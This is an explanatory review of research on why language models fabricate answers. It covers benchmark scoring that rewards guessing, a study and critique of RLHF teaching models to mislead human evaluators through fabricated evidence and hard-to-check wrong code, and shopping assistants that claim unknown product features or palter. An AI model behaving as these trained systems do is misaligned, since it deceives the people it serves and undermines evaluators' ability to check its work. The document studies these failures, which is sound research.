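Birthdays are hard for a language model to learn because they follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from many examples and apply it to new words, but knowing a thousand birthdays does not help it work out another one. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by using a language model as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. They test the classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Leaving aside some correction terms, they prove that the model's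 rate of wrong outputs is at least twice the classifier's error rate. If the classifier can't separate true birthdays from false ones, the model will also produce false ones.

One estimate of how often this happens builds on a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of observations that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if everything in the training text is true. By contrast, models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear in the text many times.

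The result applies to models whose probabilities roughly match how often things occur in the training text, which learning to predict text encourages. Fabrication is still avoidable, since a system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never fabricate. The result gives only a minimum rate of fabrication. Models often invent references even though real publications tend to be mentioned in many places, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models may store this information poorly.

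Later training could teach a model to abstain, meaning to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Most tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability q of being right therefore scores q points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

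A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs c/(1 − c) points, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × c/(1 − c)

This is positive only when q is greater than c. For a threshold of c = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, and the *Nature* version has the correct figure.) At 60% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.2 points, so it should answer. Without the penalty, it should answer in both cases.

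Benchmark scores usually influence a model less directly than a training reward does. OpenAI's lay summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause fabricated answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluations matter because developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and models. For example, a developer choosing by accuracy alone would pick OpenAI's o4-mini over GPT-5-mini, because it scores slightly higher on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

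Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the answers were inconsistent. The safeguard cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, but raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when the researchers deducted a point for each error. The other three models showed the same pattern. Judging models by accuracy would therefore count against a useful safeguard, though the experiment didn't measure how often companies reject one for this reason.

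Stating the penalty in the question wasn't enough to stop overconfident guessing. When the instructions set a penalty equivalent to 3 or 9 points per error, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained every time.

Human approval can reward guessing even more than an ordinary test does, because evaluators sometimes give credit for wrong answers, while a test with a reliable answer key never does. If evaluators approve correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, a guess with probability q of being right scores qt + (1 − q)f on average. Suppose they give "I don't know" half a point. With the approval rates from before training in the earlier example, 0.70 for correct answers and 0.40 for wrong ones, guessing scores higher than "I don't know" only if q is above one-third. With the rates from after training, 0.85 and 0.70, guessing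 always scores higher, because even an answer that is certain to be wrong averages 0.70.

Training on approval can also reduce false answers when evaluators recognize them. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and related methods have made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can probably spot many of these, but they are much less likely to notice when a model gives the wrong birthday for a stranger.

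## The human study of misleading answers and code, and the dispute over its design

In an experiment presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on approval makes its errors more convincing to people. Earlier researchers had mostly studied misleading behavior they had induced on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive or training it to write vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether such behavior would also emerge from standard training. In 150 hours of human evaluation, they found that people became noticeably worse at spotting errors. In December 2025, three other researchers reported that the training had been far from standard, at least in the question-answering half of the study.

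### How the study worked

The study used two tasks whose outputs a computer can check for correctness. The question-answering task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answer choices for each question, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The policy had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems, and the policy had to write a solution in Python.

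Correctness, human judgment and the training score took a concrete form in each task:

| | Question answering | Programming |
|--|--|--|
| Correctness | The choice matches the answer of three to five people with no time limit | The program passes every test for the problem, 34 on average |
| Human judgment | One of 35 evaluators decides within 3 minutes | One of 10 evaluators decides within 10 minutes |
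| Training score | A reward model rates the answer and argument | The program passes the two simplest tests |

For question answering, the researchers first taught Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they taught DeepSeek-Coder-7B to imitate reference solutions to 2,148 problems. They then applied RLHF with proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm.

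They ran the question-answering training twice, with different reward models. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgments of answers with arguments, which came from an earlier study of debate. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they used the two simplest tests instead.

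Wen and colleagues screened their evaluators. They hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and kept 35 after a trial round. They dropped people with very low accuracy, and especially those who blindly agreed with the model. For programming, they hired 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering and kept 10. These evaluators could run each program on their own tests, but the interface stopped them from copying the code into ChatGPT.

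For each task, the evaluators judged outputs that the policies before and after RLHF had produced for 250 questions. They did not know which policy had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and anything above 50 counted as approval.

### What happened to the evaluators' judgment

Approval rose in all three setups while correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, correctness fell by 1.8 percentage points.

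| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|--|--|--|--|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setup, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

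The false positive rate is the most direct measure of how convincing the errors were. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both policies got wrong, roughly 100 in each setup. This largely rules out the possibility that the rate rose because obvious mistakes had been fixed. The comparison is very well controlled for question answering, where each question had only one wrong choice, so both policies picked the same wrong answer and only their arguments differed. It is less well controlled for programming, because two wrong programs for the same problem can be wrong to different degrees.

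Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones do not explain the result. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The increases were statistically significant in all three setups, though only just in programming (p = 0.049), where there were ten evaluators. Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the model's outputs after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

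The results on confidence are harder to interpret. After RLHF, evaluators more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence and wrong programs with 75% confidence. But the payments in programming encouraged people to sound sure. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would earn an average of $5 for declaring full certainty either way, $3 for 75% confidence and $2 for "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure", and they warn against reading the stated confidence levels as real probabilities. The payments were the same for the models before and after RLHF, so they don't account for the difference between the two.

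As a control, the researchers also trained policies directly on correctness and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect training scores. In question answering, this training did not reward good explanations, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". The control suggests that flaws in the training score, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made errors more convincing.

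### How the wrong outputs persuaded people

The question-answering policy made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but evaluators found the later evidence more believable. One question was about redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both times, the policy wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more money. Before RLHF, it gave a loose argument about subscriptions and publication fees. After RLHF, it gave what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers and a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. An evaluator agreed because of the statement and the statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. Even accurate figures about national economies would not have shown that publishers earn more.

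Some of the evidence was real but did not support the answer. One question was whether beings called Belphins in a science fiction story are robots or aliens, and both policies wrongly chose aliens. The starting policy quoted a line of dialogue about people being happy, and an evaluator noticed that the line had nothing to do with robots. The trained policy picked passages that seemed to fit, and an evaluator wrote that the policy had provided the evidence needed. Checking that quotations appear in the story doesn't catch this kind of error.

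Arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, the policy's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and then shifted to supporting the other, which helped evaluators notice and reject wrong answers. After RLHF, the arguments usually supported one answer throughout, so evaluators lost that clue. Faulty reasoning about causes also became harder to see.

In programming, wrong programs from the starting policy typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues describe wrong programs from the trained policy that passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests. One problem gives a list of 1s and −1s and asks, for various stretches of the list, whether someone could rearrange the numbers so that the stretch adds up to zero. The starting policy's program made this decision in a short function named "check". The function looked only at the two ends of the stretch,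 and evaluators could find this mistake by reading the code. The trained policy's program had no such function. It sorted the queries, kept a running total and used nested loops. Evaluators struggled to follow it and relied on their tests, which it passed. It passed only 26.8% of the full set of APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting policy's program.

In another example, the trained policy did better than the starting policy. Its program passed 26.8% of the full tests and the starting policy's passed none, yet an evaluator was 100% sure that the trained policy's program was correct. Overall, the wrong programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program. They also contained fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

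Wen and colleagues modeled the training score on the simple tests that evaluators write, so programs that scored well in training would often do well on the evaluators' tests too. This explanation is simpler than their suggestion that the policy may have learned to predict the tests people write. The programming result therefore shows what happens when a policy optimizes a close imitation of a hurried check. It is weaker evidence that a policy trained on one kind of reward will fool people who judge quite differently. The question-answering results seem to offer better evidence of that, but they have more serious problems.

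### What the critics found in the training code

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had planned to build on the study but ended up writing *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), which also appeared at ICLR 2026. They used the published code to rerun the question-answering training with the general reward model. At first the results looked like the original's, with the training score rising and accuracy falling slightly. Then they noticed that the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting policy that came with the published code already favored B, choosing it for 88.5% of questions. Wen and colleagues had not known about this.

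The code cut each story off after about 482 tokens. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but the policy received about a tenth of an average story. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set lacked the necessary information. Some of these judgments could be wrong, but GPT-4o picked the correct answer from the full story more than 90% of the time.

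The reward models had even less information, because they received the question, the two choices and the policy's argument, but none of the story. They could assess whether an argument was well made, but not whether the events it described happened in the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained to predict human verdicts without the stories.

Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper never mentions these features. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy saw the beginning of it, so a reader could not tell from the table what each model had seen.

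The starting policy was right about 52% of the time on two-choice questions, barely better than chance, and training under these conditions could do little to improve its accuracy. By the earlier algebra, any gain in reward therefore had to come mainly from arguments that scored well.

To see what would happen under better conditions, Chandna and colleagues changed three things:

- They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model.
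- They replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that can take in 128,000 tokens.
- They had the policy reason first and answer afterwards, and gave the reward model a more detailed prompt.

Accuracy now rose along with the training score, from 49% to 72%, or from 36% to 70% on the training curve in their appendix. In the original study, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

They then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one change to see how much it mattered. They brought back the shortened stories and the reward model without the story, but kept the newer model and the new prompts. The results fit into a table with one empty cell:

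| | Shortened story for the policy, none for the reward model | Full story for both |
|--|--|--|
| Llama 2, answer first | Score rises, accuracy falls slightly | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Accuracy stays near chance, no reward hacking | Score and accuracy both rise |

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Chandna and colleagues define it here as a rising training score with falling accuracy, and by that definition it had already disappeared in the ablation. Restoring the full story greatly improved accuracy, so the missing information had held accuracy down, but on its own it did not produce reward hacking in the newer model. The critique's summary therefore claims more than the ablation supports when it attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information. Either the older model or the older prompts must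 have contributed, and no experiment separated the two. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original result looks fragile in either case, because it depended on one particular model or on unrealistic prompts.

Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than that of Wen and colleagues, who described it as a large gain in the training score without a similar gain in correctness. If the score rose in the ablation while accuracy stayed near chance, that run would still fit the broader description. In the original study, accuracy fell by less than two points, on a task where the policy was barely beating chance. The difference between "reward hacking" and "no reward hacking" might then depend only on whether accuracy fell slightly or stayed level.

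### What the critics did not rerun

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing people would find their retrained policy's outputs. They argue that a policy has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, and that without reward hacking there is little reason to expect misled evaluators. This is a reasonable rough guide, but a policy can become more accurate and also make its remaining errors more persuasive. The retrained policy still got more than a quarter of its questions wrong, and people might have approved more of those answers than before.

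Fluri later co-wrote a paper that supports this reservation. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about misleading humans typically need validation with humans, not just scores from a model standing in for them. Wen and colleagues met this requirement, unlike the critique. But Gupta and colleagues also call for interventions and tests of alternative explanations before claiming to know what caused a behavior. The human study shows that people were misled, but the critique gives good reason to doubt that standard RLHF was the cause.

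The critics also did not retrain a policy with the task-specific reward model, the setup with the largest rise in errors. They expect it to have the same problems, since that reward model was never given the stories at any stage. Computing costs limited their experiments because each run with full stories took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

Chandna and colleagues also did not retrain the programming policy. They found that the code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which removed part of the text in roughly 30% of cases (35% in their summary), and limited programs to the same length. They suggest that the limit on programs may have rewarded dense code, because a program that ran over would lose its ending and probably fail. That could explain part of the drop in readability. It explains less well why wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests, which the training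 score encouraged anyway. In the December 2025 version of their critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts accounted for most of the effect in programming.

### The reply from the original researchers

The same version includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who stand by their claim that the misleading behavior was unintended. They write that they deliberately designed the reward models' flaws to imitate flawed supervision, but never prompted or trained the policy to deceive people, or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. In their view, the reward models' flaws differ enough from those of human evaluators that deceiving humans counts as an unintended result. They add that intentionality is a spectrum and that people can disagree about where to draw the line.

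They also defend the setup as realistic. Popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and while the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, many others can't. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Earlier studies of debate had likewise used judges who could not read the whole story.

The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing, because the study's evaluators still had three minutes with the story. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier debate research also had help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Without that help, a judge who has not seen the story cannot tell real quotations from invented ones. The extra computation that long inputs require is also a weak reason for using 482 tokens with a model that accepts 4,096.

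The reply also describes the study as a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to show an unwanted behavior so they can study it. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with such experiments.

The critics' description has a similar problem. They call the missing information a bug, but also say that it moves the study closer to research that induces deception on purpose. If it was a bug, nobody intended it to make the policy misleading. How often real training looks like this matters more. The setup is a poor model of careful training, because developers would not normally ask a policy about documents while hiding most of the text. It is a better model of what happens when users ask assistants about files that are too long for them or that failed to load, and when people rate answers about documents they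 have not read.

Chandna and colleagues think that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and they note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they object that the study provides little evidence about how strong the effect is when developers train on ratings from paid annotators, and they think its effect sizes are probably much too large.

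### A policy that could not know the answer

The shortened stories weaken the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, and they also make its question-answering half an unusually clear example of a model that misleads people without knowing the right answer. Neither side draws this conclusion, but it follows from facts they agree on.

When the policy and the reward model could both read the story, giving correct answers became a good way to earn reward, and accuracy rose. The 24-point increase in false positives comes from training in which the policy mostly could not get the answer right, so it should not be used to estimate what happens when a company trains an assistant that can read the documents it is asked about.

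The second part depends on where a right answer could have come from. For nearly nine in ten stories, by GPT-4o's count, the text that the policy received did not settle the question. In those cases, the policy could not have been concealing an answer it had read. It also stated its choice before writing the argument, so the argument did not help it decide. In the rerun, it gave the same letter almost every time, so its choice hardly depended on the question. Yet people approved about two-thirds of the arguments for wrong answers that Wen and colleagues showed them.

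The policy probably had no hidden answer to most of the questions. About one story in ten did contain enough information to answer, and the policy might occasionally have guessed from the wording of the choices or remembered a text from its original training. This conclusion also assumes that the outputs shown to evaluators came from shortened stories too, as accuracy near chance suggests.

The policy may still have represented the rest of the story as missing and filled the gap anyway, in which case its answers were known guesses. The human study was not designed to distinguish known guesses from answers given without a settled belief.

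The programming half of the study gives less reason than the other half to believe that the policy lacked the answer. Its policy saw the whole problem about two-thirds of the time and may have had enough information to recognize a bug in its own code. A wrong program that passed an evaluator's tests could therefore be an honest error, a guess or something closer to a lie.

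## What trained assistants say when a fact is withheld from them

Wen and colleagues' code cut the stories short, so their policy lacked the answers to most of its questions, though they had not planned this as a test of ignorance. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) withheld facts on purpose. They gave an AI shopping assistant product information that listed a feature as present, absent or "not specified", and compared what the assistant told customers before and after RLHF.

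The experiment takes place in an invented online shop called Marketplace. Each scenario has three products of one kind, such as televisions or vacuum cleaners, with eight features each. The assistant sees the features, but the customer sees only the prices. The customer asks which products have a particular feature, such as an 8K screen.

Liang and colleagues wrote three versions of the entry for the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios, making 3,600 scenarios. They chose the cheapest product because customers would most like to hear that it has the feature. Another language model read each reply and recorded whether the assistant had said the feature was present, said it was absent or left the question open.

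The trained assistants came from an earlier paper by much the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and provided the "human" feedback for their training. It talked to the assistant, decided what to buy and compared pairs of conversations for customer satisfaction, before learning whether the product had the feature. The assistants learned from 10,000 such comparisons. Since the simulated customer could not see the features, a false "yes" could do as well in these comparisons as a true one.

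These are the results for Llama-3-8B before and after this training:

| Product information | Assistant called the feature present | Called it absent | Left it open |
|--|--|--|--|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 3.7% → 1.2% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 16.8% → 5.8% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 61.9% → 25.8% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

The older Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. Its positive claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the information was missing, and from 18.8% to 70.9% when the feature was absent.

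After training, a customer has much less reason to trust a "yes" from the assistant. If the three versions are equally common, the product information supports 73% of Llama-3-8B's positive claims before training and 39% afterwards.

### Missing facts and contradicted facts

When the entry reads "not specified", the assistant has no right answer to hide, because the product is invented and the assistant cannot have read about it elsewhere. In one example, a customer wanted a microwave oven with a quick-start button. Before RLHF, the assistant said that two of the ovens had the button and that the information about the third was unclear. After RLHF, it said that all three had the button and recommended the third, the cheapest at $377, although nothing in the scenario shows whether that oven has one.

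These replies look more like guesses the assistant knew were guesses than like output from a model with no settled belief. The assistant's input included the words "not specified", and before training it left the question open 62.3% of the time, so it was able to use that information. After training, it stopped reporting that it didn't know. Another possibility is that training taught it to answer "yes" almost regardless of the entry, in which case it may no longer have treated the missing information as a reason for doubt.

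When the entry lists the feature as absent and the assistant says it is present, the assistant contradicts the right answer it was given, which is closer to lying. But a small model can misread a table, and Llama-3-8B falsely said the feature was present in 11.8% of these cases even before RLHF. To call the false claims it made after RLHF lies, we would also have to show that the assistant still believed the feature was absent.

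Liang and colleagues call a positive claim deceptive both when the information is missing and when the feature is absent. They used the Breslow–Day test, which compares changes in odds, to check whether RLHF increased such claims more when the information was missing. The odds of a positive claim rose about 21-fold when the information was missing and about 16-fold when the feature was absent, a difference they report as highly significant (χ² = 15.34, p < 0.0001).

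That result is weaker than it looks. As a ratio of percentages, the increase was larger when the feature was absent (nearly sixfold) than when it was present (fourfold). The statistical test also seems to overstate the amount of data. With 1,200 scenarios in each version, the published percentages give a statistic of only about 3, below the usual threshold for significance. The reported figure would fit if the test counted five rounds of evaluation on the same scenarios as separate cases. The large increase in both situations is much better established than the difference between them.

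The trained assistant's claims still depended partly on the facts. It called the feature present 30 percentage points more often when the feature was present than when it was absent, down from 76 points before training. Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the assistant's claims followed its own beliefs. They asked it separately whether the product had the feature, with "yes" and "no" as the only options, and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief, p. They set the claim, y, to 1 if the assistant told the customer that the feature was present, and to 0 if it denied this. The Bullshit Index is then

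BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims:

r = (mean belief when claiming "true" − mean belief when claiming "false") / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true. An index near 0 means that claims depend closely on beliefs, and an index near 1 means that claims hardly depend on beliefs.

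For example, suppose a model has beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 about four statements. It could make its claims in three ways:

| Belief | Honest claims | Reversed claims | Unrelated claims |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0.9 | True | False | True |
| 0.8 | True | False | False |
| 0.2 | False | True | False |
| 0.1 | False | True | True |
| **Correlation** | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| **Bullshit Index** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

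In the honest case, the mean belief is 0.85 for the statements the model claims are true and 0.15 for the others. These means differ by 0.70, σ is about 0.354 and √(q(1 − q)) is 0.5, so the correlation r is about 0.99. In the unrelated case, both means are 0.5, so r is zero.

A consistent liar gets the same low score as an honest speaker, in line with Frankfurt's account, but the sign of the correlation distinguishes them.

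The index is defined only if both beliefs and claims vary. If the model claims that all four statements are true, there are no "false" claims to average, so the index cannot score it, even though a salesman who says yes to everything is an obvious candidate for a bullshitter. The formula is also undefined if all the beliefs are equal, because σ is then zero. An assistant with no information about four products might sensibly give each a probability of 0.5, and the index could not then score its claims about them.

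The index can also mislead when beliefs differ only slightly. Suppose the four beliefs are 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, and the model flatly asserts the first two statements and denies the others. The correlation is 0.95 and the index is 0.05, almost as good as the honest score above. But the model is barely more confident in these answers than it would be in a coin toss. The index measures whether claims rise and fall with beliefs, so it can fail to detect that the model is presenting guesses as knowledge.

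A high index doesn't rule out lies either. In the column of unrelated claims, the model asserts one that it gives a probability of 0.1 and denies another that it gives 0.8. Either answer, taken alone, could be a lie.

Liang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini show how much the choice of cases matters. BullshitEval, their own collection, has 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant, but they used only those that stated a drawback, such as an investment fund's high risk. GPT-4o-mini's index was 0.952 and GPT-4o's was 0.987. A model that understood these scenarios would believe in nearly every drawback, so its beliefs would vary little and their correlation with its statements could be low whatever it told users. The published correlations are also inconsistent with the index scores. The paper gives GPT-4o-mini's correlation as −0.48, which would make its index 0.52, so the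 published correlation is probably ten times too large in magnitude.

The Marketplace comparison is more informative because its products differ. On the original test scenarios, the index rose by 0.285 after RLHF (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The assistant's claims changed more than its measured beliefs. It became much more likely to assert that a product had a feature, especially when it assigned that a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model was less confused about the truth than "uncommitted to reporting it".

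This is evidence that some of the false claims about absent features were close to lies. The evidence is harder to apply to missing information, because the question about belief had no "don't know" option. A probability of 0.5 could come from a model that had detected that the information was missing or from one with no settled attitude. The analysis also groups claims by strength of belief rather than by what the product information contained, so it does not show how beliefs changed in each situation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the measured probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

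### The cost to buyers

The Marketplace studies also measured how well customers chose. Buying a product without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. If the product has the feature, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $400 when the cheapest suitable product costs $300 scores 0.75.

Liang and colleagues had a language model label the assistant's replies for four kinds of misleading talk, and then estimated how much each lowered the buyer's score:

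| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|--|--|--|
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Paltering (true statements that mislead) | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Weasel words (vague qualifiers) | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Empty rhetoric | +0.11 | +0.08 |

Only the first two had a statistically significant effect after training. Unverified claims became much more common, though each was about as harmful as before. Paltering became more common and more harmful.

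An AI model can palter about a fact it does not know, as one of the examples shows. A customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. Before RLHF, the assistant correctly recommended a $302 vacuum that had one. After RLHF, it recommended a $268 vacuum whose filter type was not specified, calling it the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement". It praised the price and the bagless design but never told the customer that it did not know the filter type.

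The estimates for the four kinds of talk depend on labels that people apply inconsistently. When ten people judged each of 30 BullshitEval replies, their agreement ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labeling model matched the majority verdict 70 to 90% of the time. This affects the main before-and-after results less, since they depend only on whether the assistant said a feature was present.

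*RLHS*, by Liang and colleagues, reports more direct evidence of harm from a trial with 200 people. Half of them used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate satisfaction. Their average rating of it fell from 3.74 out of 5 to 2.65 after buyers learned whether their purchases had the required feature. Their average score for the purchase was −0.16, so they would have done better to buy nothing. The other half used an assistant trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, and their average score was 0.43. No one used the assistant as it was before RLHF, so the trial does not show how much of the harm RLHF added.

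Both trained assistants were small models from 2023 and 2024, and their training rewarded one narrow kind of conversation. The effects outside the shop were smaller. The four kinds of misleading talk increased by about 8 to 10% on BullshitEval, and the average score on general hallucination tests barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.43. The 84.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a commercial assistant would invent a missing fact. Such an assistant learns from many tasks, including some where the grader can check the answer.

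Training models to sell can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested whether more persuasive models are also less accurate when they talk to real people. In it, 19 language models tried to change the opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A language model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

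The models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence. This prompt moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple request to be persuasive. But it also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others, and 62% of its claims were accurate with the prompt, compared with 78% without it.

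Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. They used it for best-of-N selection, sending the highest-scoring of at least 12 replies at each turn. For the open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, without changing the models that wrote the replies.

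When the researchers trained the same Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 percentage points, with no significant change in persuasion. They also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Conversations in these conditions contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate (about seven), compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate (about one), across all conditions.

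The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy could therefore be a side effect of making as many claims as possible.

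This would make sense if the models ran out of facts they had good evidence for and began to guess. But they could also have repeated mistakes they had learned, or made claims that they internally represented as false. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims against outside evidence but did not measure whether the models represented them as true. The models also had instructions to argue for one side, so their false claims may not reflect how they would answer an ordinary question.

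*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, supports the idea that the amount of information matters. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and it wrote 294 words per reply compared with their 54 or so. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

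### Newer shopping assistants

Some recent models handle missing product information much better than the trained Marketplace assistants did. In *CARTBench*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 169 cases drawn from real shopping requests, using 1,603 product records in which missing details were not filled in. The models could not browse the web and were instructed to support their claims and leave unknowns open.

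GPT-6.1 Sol passed 95.9% of the core checks, which covered accuracy, the customer's requirements and the handling of uncertainty. Claude Opus 5 passed 89.0%, and the smallest open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, passed 68.9%. These results cannot show how RLHF changed the models, because Dai and colleagues did not test earlier versions without it. The instructions also make the test easier than an ordinary sales conversation.

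Even so, every model sometimes added product details that the records did not support. This was the most common kind of core failure, at 30.8% of the total. When a fact that could decide the purchase was unknown, an average of 19.4% of replies contained an unsupported claim about a product.

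## How to tell whether a model knows the answer it gets wrong

When a shopping assistant describes a feature that the product record doesn't mention, the reply alone does not show what information the assistant had. A model that gives a wrong answer might have the right one internally but fail to produce it. It might lack the right answer but have an internal signal that it is guessing, or it might have neither. Researchers have looked inside models for signs of each case and have also devised tests that need only the model's replies.

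### Right answers that a model does not produce

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models contain more facts than they express. The researchers put about 1,700 questions to three small open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions had short answers that were hard to guess, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain vehicle. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. If the reference answer was not among a model's answers, the researchers added it.

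They measured knowledge by pairing every correct answer on the list with every incorrect one and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer got the higher score. A model that always scores the correct answer higher gets 1, and random scoring gets about 0.5.

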